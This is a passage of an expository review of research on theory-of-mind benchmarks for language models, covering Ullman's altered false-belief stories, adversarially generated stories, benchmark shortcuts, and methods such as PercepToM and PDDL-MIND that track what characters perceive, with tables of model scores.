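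In Kosinski's story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, so she should believe the label. Ullman changed the story so that the bag is made of transparent plastic and Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of".

Changing only what Sam can see turns the false-belief story into a true-belief story. A model that has learned to expect a mistaken character in such stories will get Sam's belief wrong. Many children of about four to six also fail true-belief tasks, though perhaps for different reasons.

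Other changes had similar effects. GPT-3.5 still favoured "chocolate" when Sam could not read, when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and even when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In a story where Mark moves a cat while John is out, putting the cat in see-through containers made no difference. The model even expected Mark to think the cat was in its old place.

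Ullman tested variations of only two stories on one model, and some of the results were fragile. When the transparent-bag story ended with "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%. An earlier version of the paper reported the reverse because the prompt contained an extra space.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which models go wrong. They took 14 stories about transparent containers and added the missing inferences to the text one by one. In each story, a character reads a container's incorrect label and is delighted, and the model has to say which food she loves. They collected 20 answers per story from each model. They added the last two rows later, after OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 they had used.

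| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | – | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models struggle with this story because they learn only from text and have never seen a transparent bag. But telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside did not help. Saying that the character recognised the contents helped most, so GPT-4 seems to have had trouble inferring what she knew from what she could see. This evidence is limited, because saying that she recognises the contents comes close to giving the answer away. Pi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study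 in which people did relatively poorly on the transparent version, so failing it does not set models apart from people as clearly as Ullman's examples suggest.

Newer models do better with such changes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote a new story for each of Ullman's principles, since newer models might have seen his stories in training. They tested models including GPT-5 and Claude, and ran Claude with and without its reasoning mode. Models that reason before answering consistently handled altered stories and wording better. The researchers think reasoning makes models more reliable at using abilities they already had, rather than giving them a new way of thinking about minds.

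### Stories built to be difficult

Ullman chose his changes by hand, but Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, automated the search for stories that a model gets wrong. Their program builds a story from simple events, such as someone entering a room, moving an object or passing on news. After each event, it updates a record of where everything is and what each character knows, so it can work out the correct answers without a language model.

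The record supports questions such as "Does Anne know that the apple is salted?" It also allows for secret onlookers and for people who miss something in front of them because they are looking at their phones, so being in the room is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing what happened there.

The program extends its stories a few events at a time and gives priority to those with the lowest value of

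f(s) = g(s) + h(s).

Here s is the story so far, and g(s) is the proportion of questions about it that the model answers correctly. The term h(s) is a small penalty for stories that are unlikely to end up with the required features, such as a certain number of characters.

For the hardest types of story, this search brought GPT-4o's score down to 9% and Llama-3.1-70B's to 0%. These figures are often less informative than they look, because the program had kept the stories that each model found hardest. GPT-4o scored 61% on a random sample of questions about all the stories built to defeat it, and 68% on stories built to defeat Llama.

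Many of the errors may have little to do with who knows what. Sclar and colleagues compared two kinds of questions: those whose answer depends on which character is asked about, and those whose answer is the same for every character. GPT-4o got 58% of the first kind right but only 37% of the second. The researchers conclude that models are poor at state tracking, since a model can answer the second kind just by keeping a correct record of events. But a model would also fail these questions if it wrongly treated a character as having missed something, as GPT-3.5 seemed to do with the transparent bag.

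The distinction matters for other tests too. When the researchers generated simple stories at random, more than 90% of the questions had the same answer for every character. A model could do well on such a test without distinguishing one character's knowledge from another's.

### Scoring well without tracking access

A model's training data may include a test, or something very like it. Ullman warned that publishing his stories would help later models pass them, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested may have been trained on the public benchmarks. Using newly written stories rules out memorised answers, but a model can still rely on a memorised pattern. Sclar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on nearly 80,000 of their examples, and its score on ToMi, an older set of Sally-Anne-style stories, rose from 68% to 95%. Its score on FANToM's strict overall measure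 stayed below 1%. The researchers attribute this to FANToM's much longer conversations, but it also shows that a gain on one kind of story may not carry over to another. Ullman's altered stories control better for memorised patterns, because a model that repeats the usual answer gets them wrong.

Cue phrases are another shortcut. Kosinski's story includes the statement that Sam "cannot see what is inside the bag", and a model could learn to link such phrases with ignorance without working out what Sam can see. SimpleToM excludes this shortcut by leaving out words about seeing and noticing. FANToM has no narrator to supply them, but people in the conversations announce when they leave or return. Since the questions are always about something that a new arrival missed, a model could often succeed by answering that the latest arrival does not know and everyone else does. Also asking about things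 said after that person arrived would expose models that use this rule.

A model might also repeat whatever is most prominent in the text. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by making the wrong answers to belief questions share more words with the conversation than the right ones, so copying lowers a model's score.

The simplest shortcut for a model is to always answer that people don't know. FANToM rules this out because each conversation includes people who know the information as well as someone who doesn't. Ullman's transparent-bag story also rules it out, but a model could pass that story by always naming the bag's real contents. To rule out both shortcuts, a test has to pair the transparent bag with the opaque one and require the right answer to each.

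SimpleToM's awareness question has no such control. The correct answer is always "no", as it is for Polly and the drawer, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. This may be why Llama-3.2-1B scored 92% on awareness while a model from the same family with three times as many parameters scored 62%.

The same problem affects the reminders. Chung and colleagues gave 200 of SimpleToM's behaviour questions to Jev, a model designed to choose quickly between fixed options. Jev got 65% right without help and 80.5% when the awareness question appeared alongside, unanswered. Adding Jev's own answer to that question raised the score to 88.5%. Adding the opposite answer instead gave 75.5%, still above the score without help, so part of the benefit came from raising the subject of awareness. When the researchers replaced Jev's answers with a fixed "no" for every story, Jev made exactly the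 same choices as it had with its own answers, so the reminder worked just as well when it took no account of the individual story.

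## Separating perception from belief in language-model tests

In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models separately on two of the steps needed to answer a question like the one about Sally. Perception inference is working out which characters in a story perceived each event or remark. Perception-to-belief inference is working out what a character believes, given what that character perceived. Jung and colleagues concluded that models are good at the first and poor at the second, but their figures only partly support this.

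### A story worked by hand

Suppose a story consists of the sentences s_1 to s_n. Perception inference gives each sentence s_i a set P_i, containing everyone who perceived what the sentence describes. The perspective context of a character a is the part of the story that a perceived, in its original order:

C_a = (s_i : a ∈ P_i).

Perception-to-belief inference means using C_a to work out what agent a believes. If the question is where a thinks an object is, the answer is normally the object's last location in C_a.

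The table applies this to one of the stories that Jung and colleagues used, lightly reworded.

| | Sentence | Perceivers | In Lucas's perspective context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ella likes the suit | Ella | No |
| 2 | Ella goes into the cellar | Ella | No |
| 3 | Lucas goes into the cellar | Ella, Lucas | Yes |
| 4 | Benjamin goes onto the porch | Benjamin | No |
| 5 | The boots are in the cupboard | Ella, Lucas | Yes |
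| 6 | The cupboard is in the cellar | Ella, Lucas | Yes |
| 7 | Lucas leaves the cellar | Ella, Lucas | Yes |
| 8 | Benjamin leaves the porch | Benjamin | No |
| 9 | Ella likes the sweatshirt | Ella | No |
| 10 | Lucas goes onto the porch | Lucas | Yes |
| 11 | Ella moves the boots to the pantry | Ella | No |
| 12 | The pantry is in the cellar | Ella | No |

Lucas's perspective context consists of sentences 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10. The cupboard is the only location for the boots in those sentences, so he will look there. Ella's context includes sentence 11, so she will look in the pantry.

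A perspective context can leave out things the character must know. Lucas finds Ella in the cellar when he goes in, but the story doesn't state this, so his context never mentions her. The omission doesn't affect where he will look for the boots, but it could affect the answer to a question about where he thinks *Ella* will look.

The method also assumes that people believe whatever they perceive. *MuSeToM* (2026) instead tests whether models can judge if a new cue is strong enough to change what someone already believes.

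### The two datasets

The story comes from ToMi, which Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel released in 2019. A script generates the stories, and according to *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), there are 5,994 questions. ToMi builds on the ToM-bAbi dataset but varies its stories more. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) lists additions including irrelevant sentences, places and characters. A model may still be able to exploit accidental patterns in the stories, and De Haan and colleagues mention a version that other researchers reworded for this reason.

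Jung and colleagues built the Percept-ToMi dataset by taking 600 ToMi questions and recording which characters perceived the event in each sentence. They generated these lists of perceivers with a program called SymbolicToM, checked 50 of its outputs, found two kinds of error and corrected both throughout the dataset. Half the questions are first-order, about what one character believes, and half are second-order, about what one character thinks another believes. Each kind is split evenly between true and false beliefs.

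For Percept-FANToM, they did the same with the shorter FANToM conversations. A person counts as hearing everything from their first remark until the final goodbye when they leave. Someone who arrives and says the conversation sounds interesting must have overheard part of it, but counts as hearing it only from that remark on.

To test perception inference, the researchers asked models to list the characters who perceive what each sentence describes, and scored them by the share of sentences with a correct list. The prompt tells the model to assume that characters perceive everything that happens where they are and nothing that happens elsewhere. The task therefore measures whether a model can apply a stated rule to a story. It is easier than SimpleToM, where the model has to infer, without being told, that nobody can see into a sealed can.

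In the test of perception-to-belief inference, models received each sentence with a correct list of who perceived it, then answered the original question. The prompt printed in the paper contains no explanation of how perceiving something relates to believing it. On ToMi, the score is the percentage of correct answers. On FANToM, a model scores only if it correctly answers five types of question about the same piece of information.

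### What the models did with the correct perceivers

The eight models' average accuracy at perception inference was 0.781 on Percept-ToMi and 0.926 on Percept-FANToM. Two weak models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, lowered the Percept-ToMi average. The other six averaged about 0.88 on that test.

The table gives ToMi scores for the five models that Jung and colleagues tested on every version of the task. In the last two columns, the models saw only the perspective context, which the researchers derived from the correct perceivers in one column and from the model's own lists of perceivers in the other.

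| Model | Belief | Story alone | Correct perceivers added | Unperceived sentences deleted, correct perceivers | Unperceived sentences deleted, model's own lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | False | 78% | 72% | 99% | 100% |
| | True | 74% | 98% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | False | 90% | 86% | 99% | 92% |
| | True | 64% | 85% | 66% | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | False | 28% | 38% | 99% | 94% |
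| | True | 89% | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama-3 70B | False | 80% | 32% | 98% | 74% |
| | True | 45% | 81% | 68% | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | False | 60% | 61% | 97% | 96% |
| | True | 74% | 89% | 76% | 73% |

Listing the correct perceivers raised the average score on false-belief questions across all eight models only from 50% to 52%. Deleting the sentences the character had not perceived helped much more. GPT-4 Turbo scored 72.3% with the perceivers listed and 99.3% with the unperceived sentences deleted. Jung and colleagues infer that models have the information they need but cannot use it while the unperceived sentences remain.

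The true-belief results complicate this conclusion, because the correct lists of perceivers raised the eight models' average from 71% to 83%. The lists may simply have made models more likely to name the object's real location, which would raise true-belief scores and lower false-belief scores. This explanation fits Llama-3, which gained 36 points on true belief and lost 48 on false belief, but not GPT-4 Turbo, which gained 24 and lost 6, or Claude 3 Sonnet, which improved on both. Most of the models therefore seem to have made some use of the perceivers.

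The FANToM results are less informative because most scores were close to zero. In conversations where someone had missed something, GPT-4o scored 1.7% when given the conversation alone, 0.6% when given the correct listeners, and 57.1% when the unheard remarks were deleted. No other model scored above 34%, even with the remarks deleted. A model could get noticeably better at each type of question and still almost never answer all five types correctly.

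Jung and colleagues also found that models with higher theory-of-mind scores tended to do better at perception-to-belief inference, but not clearly better at perception inference. This evidence is weak because they tested only eight models. They point out that the belief test reuses the theory-of-mind questions, which may explain the correlation.

### PercepToM

The researchers turned the deletion test into a method for improving models' answers, which they call PercepToM. It has three steps:

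1. The model lists who perceived each sentence.
2. A simple program keeps only the sentences that list the character in question.
3. The model answers from what is left.

The last column of the table shows the results. Claude 3 Sonnet improved the most, from 28% to 94% on false belief. GPT-4o's score on FANToM's false-belief conversations rose from 1.7% to 56.6%.

These gains come from removing the right sentences, not simply from shortening the story. In a comparison method, the model selected the relevant part of the story before answering, and GPT-4 Turbo's false-belief score on ToMi fell to 73%.

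PercepToM did not always help. Llama-3 answered false-belief questions less accurately with it than with the story alone. On ToMi's false-belief questions, telling models to think step by step worked better than PercepToM for Llama-3 (90%) and GPT-4o (99%). Jung and colleagues tried the method only on the five models that were best at perception inference, so the results are little evidence of how it would affect weaker ones.

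Deleting sentences also helped surprisingly little on true-belief questions. Even with the correct perceivers, when its text contained only what the character had perceived, GPT-4o got a third of them wrong. The wording of the questions may be part of the problem. SymbolicToM, which answered nearly all of these questions correctly, also replaces "Where will Bob look for the celery?" with "Where is the celery?" Asking where someone will look may lead a model to answer as if that person were mistaken, as the word "first" seems to do with five-year-olds. Another possible cause is that half the questions are second-order, and a perspective context may leave out the other person.

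### How one wrong sentence can spoil the answer

Perception inference scores weight every sentence equally, but the answer usually depends on one or two of them. The table shows how three sets of mistakes would affect the results for the story about the boots.

| Mistake | Sentences right | Where Lucas will look |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Ella out of the witnesses to Lucas's exit | 11 of 12 (92%) | Cupboard (right) |
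| Leaving Benjamin out of sentences 4 and 8, and Ella out of 1 and 9 | 8 of 12 (67%) | Cupboard (right) |
| Counting Lucas as a witness to the move | 11 of 12 (92%) | Pantry (wrong) |

Jung and colleagues print a sample output that contains the first mistake. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on false-belief stories was 95%, equivalent to six mistakes in ten stories of this length. If all six were about whether the character saw the move, six of the ten answers would be wrong.

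The last two columns of the results table give a better idea of how often this happened. They differ only in whether sentences were deleted according to the correct perceivers or the model's own lists. On false belief in ToMi, Llama-3 scored 24 points lower with its own lists and GPT-4o scored 8 points lower, while GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral scored almost the same. In FANToM's false-belief conversations, no model dropped more than 3 points. So most of these models inferred perception well enough for the sentences that mattered, but Llama-3 often made errors on important sentences in ToMi.

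This problem with the averages does not affect the perception-to-belief results, because there the researchers supplied the correct perceivers.

### What a correct answer shows

The boots are only ever in the cupboard or the pantry, so a model could choose the cupboard just by following the children's rule that people who miss something get it wrong.

PercepToM requires even less of the model. Once the program has removed the move from the story, the text mentions only one place for the boots, and the model only has to find it. The method gets good answers by turning a question about belief into a reading-comprehension question, so its success does not show that the model can reason from perception to belief. A third hiding place would make the original test more informative, as it would with children.

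### Why deleting sentences helps

Jung and colleagues attribute the failures to weak inhibitory control, the ability to ignore irrelevant information while pursuing a goal. This ability is closely linked to theory of mind in children, but weak inhibitory control is only one of several explanations that fit the models' results.

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, found that models can ignore an event a character did not see if the text says plainly that the character does not know about it. Without deleting anything from the Percept-ToMi stories, they added a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" before each event the character had missed. False-belief scores rose substantially, and true-belief scores did not fall. Jung and colleagues' lists of perceivers had contained the same information, but only by leaving out the character's name. The models may therefore have had trouble inferring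 that a character who did not see an event does not know about it. GPT-4 also did much better on the transparent-bag stories when the text said that the character recognised the contents.

Jeon and Lee describe their result as evidence of inhibition, but by "inhibition" they mean only that the model answers correctly while the unseen events are still in the prompt. They make no claim about what happens inside the model.

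The researchers also think that strict output formats make models worse at judging what people know. They checked 50 questions by hand, with GPT-3.5 Turbo either copying out the events a character knew about or explained freely what the character did and did not know. In 18% of questions, the copied text included events the character had missed, and in 30% it left out events the character knew about. In the free explanations, these errors occurred in 2% and 6% of questions. The format could explain some errors in the perceiver lists, which models had to write in JSON, a structured data format. It explains less about the perception-to-belief test, where models only had to read JSON.

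Models may instead make each inference correctly but fail to connect them. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen2.5 models write an if-then rule before answering, such as "if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it". This changed scores on ToMi by −4 to +15 points, and the two largest models gained less than 3. Training made more difference. Models rewarded for writing a rule and answering correctly scored 78–86%, compared with 68–75% for models trained to reason freely. But the rewards did not depend on whether the rule was true, so the gain may come from the short, fixed format.

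Deleting sentences also leaves fewer events to keep track of, which would help if the main problem is state tracking. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* that this is the main problem in several harder tests.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole comparison on the leading models of late 2026, but several studies cover parts of it with newer models than Jung and colleagues used. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares step-by-step reasoning with SimToM, an earlier method that also removes what a character did not perceive. It uses FANToM's belief questions, scored one at a time, and Hi-ToM, a set of stories with beliefs nested up to four deep. The Hi-ToM columns show only the first-order questions.

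| Model | FANToM, step by step | FANToM, filtered | Hi-ToM, step by step | Hi-ToM, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 93% | 89% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 85% | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 86% | 95% | 88% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 69% | 75% | 94% | 91% |

Filtering still helped with conversations, but only by 2 to 6 points. It made three of the four models worse at simple belief questions about stories, though each Hi-ToM figure is based on only 80 questions.

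In *CogRSI*, the closest thing to a replication, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-35B on Percept-ToMi with reasoning mode off, using either the model's own lists of perceivers or the correct ones. They tested both PercepToM and a method that keeps the whole story and marks who witnessed each sentence.

| Question | No perceivers | Deleted, own lists | Deleted, correct lists | Marked, own lists | Marked, correct lists |
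|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order false belief | 85% | 89% | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| Second-order false belief | 92% | 2% | 73% | 93% | 91% |
| First-order true belief | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% | 66% |
| Second-order true belief | 6% | 47% | 19% | 3% | 35% |

This model handled false beliefs well without being told who perceived what, so adding the perceivers could improve little. It had trouble with true beliefs, as many children aged four to six do. GPT-4o and Llama-3 had already shown the same pattern when given only the story. The model's 6% score on second-order true belief is so far below the 50% expected from guessing between two places that something must have led it to choose the wrong one. Since even the correct perceivers raised this score only to 35%, the questions may also be flawed.

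Giving models the correct perceivers helped when they could still see the whole story, mostly with true beliefs. This is further evidence against the claim that models cannot use such information. However, the marking method also samples six answers and settles close disagreements among them using a written principle about what characters can know, so it gives the model more help than the 2024 test did. When Zheng and colleagues compared marking and deletion within the same procedure, marking scored only 1.3 points higher on average across several sets of stories.

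Deletion worked very poorly on second-order false beliefs. The model scored 2% with its own lists of who perceived what and 73% with the correct lists, so most of its errors came from mistakes in the lists. Nested beliefs also require more than one round of filtering. To work out where Ella thinks Lucas will look, one has to keep only what Ella perceived, and then keep only the part of it that Lucas also perceived. *Decompose-ToM* (2025) repeats the filtering for each person in the question. On Hi-ToM, PercepToM did worse than asking the question directly with all five models that Zheng and colleagues tested.

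Deleting a hidden fact from a story can make a model worse at identifying who knows it. On SimpleToM, PercepToM raised Qwen3.5-35B's score on predicting what a character will do from 72% to 80%, and on judging whether the action was reasonable from 50% to 69%. But its score on whether the character was aware of the hidden fact fell from 95% to 71%. For example, removing the mould from Mary's story probably makes it easier to predict that she will pay, but harder to interpret a question about whether she knows about the mould.

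Newer models still misjudge who has heard what in a conversation. Lei and colleagues built a method that updates a record of each character's perspective, and it answered 86–98% of FANToM's belief questions correctly. Many of the remaining errors were of this kind. For example, a model might assume that someone who heard only the end of a discussion had heard all of it.

In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness using a broader test. They gave ten models lists of beliefs from 895 short stories and asked whether the information in each was private, shared or public. The models were right 56% to 75% of the time, with GPT-5 at 67%. These scores are lower than those for perception inference in 2024, but the task is harder, because a model has to work out who has the information when people may have inferred it or heard it from someone else. The reference answers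 also came from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had agreed with human annotators on 94% of labels in a small trial.

Some models in that study answered every question about a story correctly while recording that an absent character knew about an event.

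## Computing access outside the model to locate its errors

When a model wrongly answers a question about Sally, researchers can look for the cause by having a program do one step for it. If the errors disappear, the model was probably going wrong at that step. If they remain, at least some have another cause.

Suppose a model gets a proportion e of the questions wrong by itself and e′ with the program's help. The replaced step then accounts for

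(e − e′) / e

of the errors. A fall from 20% wrong to 5% wrong, for example, attributes three-quarters of the errors to that step.

This fraction means little unless the program does its step correctly and does nothing else. PercepToM does more than one step, because deleting what Sally missed often leaves only one hiding place in the text. The fraction can also understate a step's importance, because if a model both misjudges who saw the move and reasons badly about belief, correcting only one fault may barely raise its score. Replacing a step shows what help a model needs, not what happens inside it. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) studies what happens inside directly.

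### SymbolicToM and SimToM

*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymbolicToM, an early method of this kind. The program goes through a story sentence by sentence and keeps a graph of how people, objects and places are connected. When Bob moves the celery into a box, the program counts everyone connected to the box as a witness, which usually means everyone in the room. It updates a separate graph for each witness and leaves Alice's unchanged if she is out of the room. To find out where Alice will look, it gives a language model only the sentences represented in her graph and the question "Where is the celery?"

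SymbolicToM raised GPT-3.5's score on ToMi's second-order false-belief questions by 78 points. But the program finds the witnesses, removes the rest of the story and simplifies the question, so the gain does not show which of these steps the model needed help with.

SimToM, from *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023), relies on the model to judge access. In response to one prompt, the model lists the events a character knows about, and in response to a second, it answers the question using only those events. When four people did the filtering instead, GPT-3.5 Turbo's false-belief score rose from 81% to 96% on ToMi, and from 70.5% to 96% on BigToM, a more varied set of stories. Poor filtering therefore accounted for about four-fifths or more of the model's errors with SimToM. This fits GPT-3.5 Turbo's poor perception inference in the later test by Jung and colleagues.

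### How PDDL-MIND keeps the record

PDDL-MIND, which Yi and colleagues released in April 2026, has a program keep track of the whole story. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a formal language for describing which actions are possible and what they change. The researchers used it to write a fixed set of rules, called a domain. For each question, they call the language model three times:

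1. The model lists the people, places and objects, and where everything is at the start.
2. The model translates the story into actions that the domain allows, such as moving, opening, grabbing, dropping and telling.
3. The model answers the question, using the record that a program has produced by running those actions.

Each action has effects, and most have preconditions. The program ignores any action whose preconditions fail. As it runs the others, it adds a "seen" entry when a person sees an object and a "heard" entry when a person hears a remark. People see what is in a room when they enter it and what is in a container when they open it. They hear anything someone says in the same place.

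Suppose the chocolate is in the kitchen, Sally is in the garden and Anne is in the hall. Sally goes into the kitchen and back out to the garden. Anne then carries the chocolate from the kitchen to the hall and says aloud that it is there.

| Action | Precondition | Change to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Sally moves to the kitchen | Sally is in the garden | Sally has seen the chocolate in the kitchen |
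| Sally moves to the garden | Sally is in the kitchen | Sally is in the garden |
| Anne moves to the kitchen | Anne is in the hall | Anne has seen the chocolate in the kitchen |
| Anne grabs the chocolate | Anne and the chocolate are in the kitchen | Anne is holding the chocolate |
| Anne moves to the hall | Anne is in the kitchen | Anne is in the hall |
| Anne drops the chocolate | Anne is in the hall, holding it | The chocolate is in the hall |
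| Anne tells where it is | None | Anne has said it, but Sally has not heard it |

The record now shows that Sally has seen the chocolate only in the kitchen and has heard nothing about it. Her belief isn't in the record, so the model still has to infer that she thinks the chocolate is in the kitchen. Unlike PercepToM, PDDL-MIND also leaves the events Sally missed in the prompt.

A translation mistake can make the record wrong. In one story, David walks to a kitchen cabinet, opens it and closes it. The model had listed the cabinet as a place, like a room, so the program recorded David as having gone there. By its rules, he was no longer in the kitchen and couldn't open anything in it. The program therefore ignored his remaining actions and recorded no cabinets as seen.

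### Scores with and without the program

Yi and colleagues tested GPT-4o on FANToM and two other benchmarks, MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM. The questions in MMToM-QA are about what someone moving around a home believes or wants, and MuMa-ToM covers the actions and conversations of several people.

| What GPT-4o worked from | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story alone, thinking step by step | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
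| Rules that GPT-4o wrote itself | 74.9% | 78.9% | 69.7% |
| Fixed rules, actions listed but not run | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| Fixed rules, actions run by the program | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |

Running the actions, which Yi and colleagues call verification, removed nearly half the remaining errors on MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM, and about a fifth on FANToM. The FANToM figure is less certain because they report the full method's score as 80.0% in one table and 78.5% in another.

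The larger gain came earlier, when GPT-4o translated the story into a list of actions. GPT-4o did this parsing itself, in separate calls and with a fixed vocabulary, although Yi and colleagues describe it as outsourced to a program. The gain therefore shows that GPT-4o could extract the events fairly well when that was its only task. Of these comparisons, only the one between listing the actions and running them measures the effect of replacing a step of the model's work with a program.

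Yi and colleagues say that the full method brings GPT-4o close to human performance on MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM. They report a human score of 82.5% on MMToM-QA, which is below the model's. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, report a human score of 93%, which would put the model somewhat below people.

### Beliefs, goals and access

The scores by question type show more clearly what the record helped with. The table below also includes DWM, a prompting method from *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (2024) in which the model itself describes the state of the story at successive points.

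| Model | Method | MMToM-QA, belief | MMToM-QA, goal | FANToM, access | FANToM, answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 85.3% | 43.5% | 27.1% | 25.9% |
| | DWM | 46.0% | 28.5% | 78.5% | 70.6% |
| | PDDL-MIND | 91.0% | 85.7% | 72.9% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Step by step | 93.3% | 51.5% | 27.1% | 26.0% |
| | DWM | 76.6% | 59.0% | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| | PDDL-MIND | 92.7% | 89.0% | 73.2% | 73.8% |
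| Kimi-K2 | Step by step | 70.6% | 42.0% | 43.8% | 26.1% |
| | DWM | 35.3% | 29.0% | 73.4% | 61.6% |
| | PDDL-MIND | 80.3% | 68.7% | 73.4% | 77.8% |

On MMToM-QA, most of the improvement was on questions about goals, and Claude's score on belief questions did not improve. A record of what someone has seen helps in inferring goals, because a person who finds an apple and leaves it probably isn't looking for one. The pattern also appears in a newer model. In Liao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 without help got 98% of the belief questions right but only 50% of the goal questions, no better than guessing between two options.

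All three models did far better on access and answerability with PDDL-MIND than with step-by-step reasoning alone. The scores for step-by-step reasoning seem surprisingly low, however, because an older GPT-4 using it in the original FANToM study correctly listed everyone who knew a fact 64% of the time. The two studies may have asked or scored the questions differently.

The access scores also show that a program is not always necessary. GPT-4o did better when it described the states itself than when a program kept the record, and Kimi-K2 did equally well either way. Only Claude did better with the program.

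With PDDL-MIND, the models still got about 27% of access questions wrong, and it is not clear why, because Yi and colleagues did not inspect any errors on FANToM. If the "heard" entries were correct, a model could read off who had heard a remark. The program may have missed someone leaving or returning, or the models may have misread the record.

### The 40 inspected errors

The researchers inspected 40 errors that GPT-4o made with the full method, 20 on MMToM-QA and 20 on MuMa-ToM. In 13 of them, the record was wrong or incomplete. In the other 27, the record was correct but GPT-4o reasoned badly from it. GPT-4o got about 12% of questions wrong with the full method, so the researchers estimate that even with a perfect record, reasoning errors would remain on about 8% of questions.

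The program had already prevented many of GPT-4o's other mistakes, so reasoning errors made up a larger share of the 27 errors that remained. We therefore can't conclude from those 27 that reasoning causes most of GPT-4o's mistakes when it has only the story.

Not all of the errors were about belief. In the example that Yi and colleagues print, Karen opens a fridge and then a microwave containing a bag of chips, and closes both without taking anything. Asked whether she was more likely to be looking for the chips or a remote control, GPT-4o chose the chips. The benchmark's logic rules out the chips because she saw them and left them. But people rarely look for a remote control in a fridge, so the model's answer is not absurd.

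### Why two studies blame different steps

Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mainly expose poor parsing and state tracking. Jung and colleagues gave models the correct answer to who perceived each event, and concluded that the models had trouble inferring what people believe from what they perceive. The studies divide the task into steps differently, so their conclusions may not conflict.

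| Work to be done | Jung and colleagues' test | PDDL-MIND |
|---|---|---|
| Work out who perceived each event | Supplied | Program |
| Gather everything that one character perceived | Model | Program |
| Keep track of where things really are | Model | Program |
| Ignore what the character missed | Model | Model |
| Infer what the character believes | Model | Model |

Suppose a model can say who saw each event but cannot put together everything that Lucas saw. Jung and colleagues would call this a failure to infer belief from perception, while Yi and colleagues would call it a failure of state tracking, so the two conclusions could describe the same weakness.

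Other results suggest that models are weak at gathering a character's perceptions. PercepToM gathers them by deleting everything the character didn't perceive, while PDDL-MIND keeps a running record of them and deletes nothing. Both improved scores substantially. The phrases that Jeon and Lee added to stories also give the model this information without hiding events.

Some of the disagreement between the studies may also come from their questions and scoring. Jung and colleagues asked only about beliefs on ToMi, while many of Yi and colleagues' questions were about goals. On FANToM, Jung and colleagues used the all-or-nothing score, while Yi and colleagues averaged over individual questions.

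### What a joint experiment would vary

To settle the matter, researchers could give the same model the same stories and questions, and vary three kinds of help independently:

- **Access:** no information, the perceivers of each event, or a running record of what each character has perceived.
- **World state:** no information, or a record of where everything really is.
- **Missed events:** left in the story, or deleted.

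If models mainly lose track of where things are, the record of the world should be enough to correct them. If they have trouble gathering a character's perceptions, the running record should help much more than separate lists of perceivers. If they cannot ignore what a character missed, deleting it should help even when they have the running record. One useful comparison would be a version of PDDL-MIND that runs every action but hides the "seen" and "heard" entries from the model. Yi and colleagues do not report this version.

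In the closest existing experiment, Liao and colleagues adapted 50 scenarios from Hi-ToM. In each, a character sees an object in one place, and the object then moves to one of two others. The character either sees the move or misses it, so each scenario has four versions. They gave GPT-4o the complete list of events and asked where the object was and where the character thought it was.

| Method, using GPT-4o | Real location correct | Belief correct | All four beliefs correct |
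|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 100% | 57% | 6% |
| PIP-ToM without separate records | 100% | 61% | 12% |
| PIP-ToM | 100% | 98.5% | 96% |

GPT-4o always located the object correctly, so its errors about belief cannot come from losing track of it. PIP-ToM, Liao and colleagues' method, keeps a separate record of what each character saw, did and heard. Without these records, answers about belief were right every time the character saw the object move, but only 22% of the time when the character missed the move. All 78 wrong answers named the object's real location.

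This is good evidence that keeping track of the world is not enough, at least for GPT-4o in stories where someone has already extracted the events. But PIP-ToM's records also exclude everything the character missed, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o misjudged who saw the move or judged it correctly and failed to use the information.

### Do the hand-written rules build in the answer?

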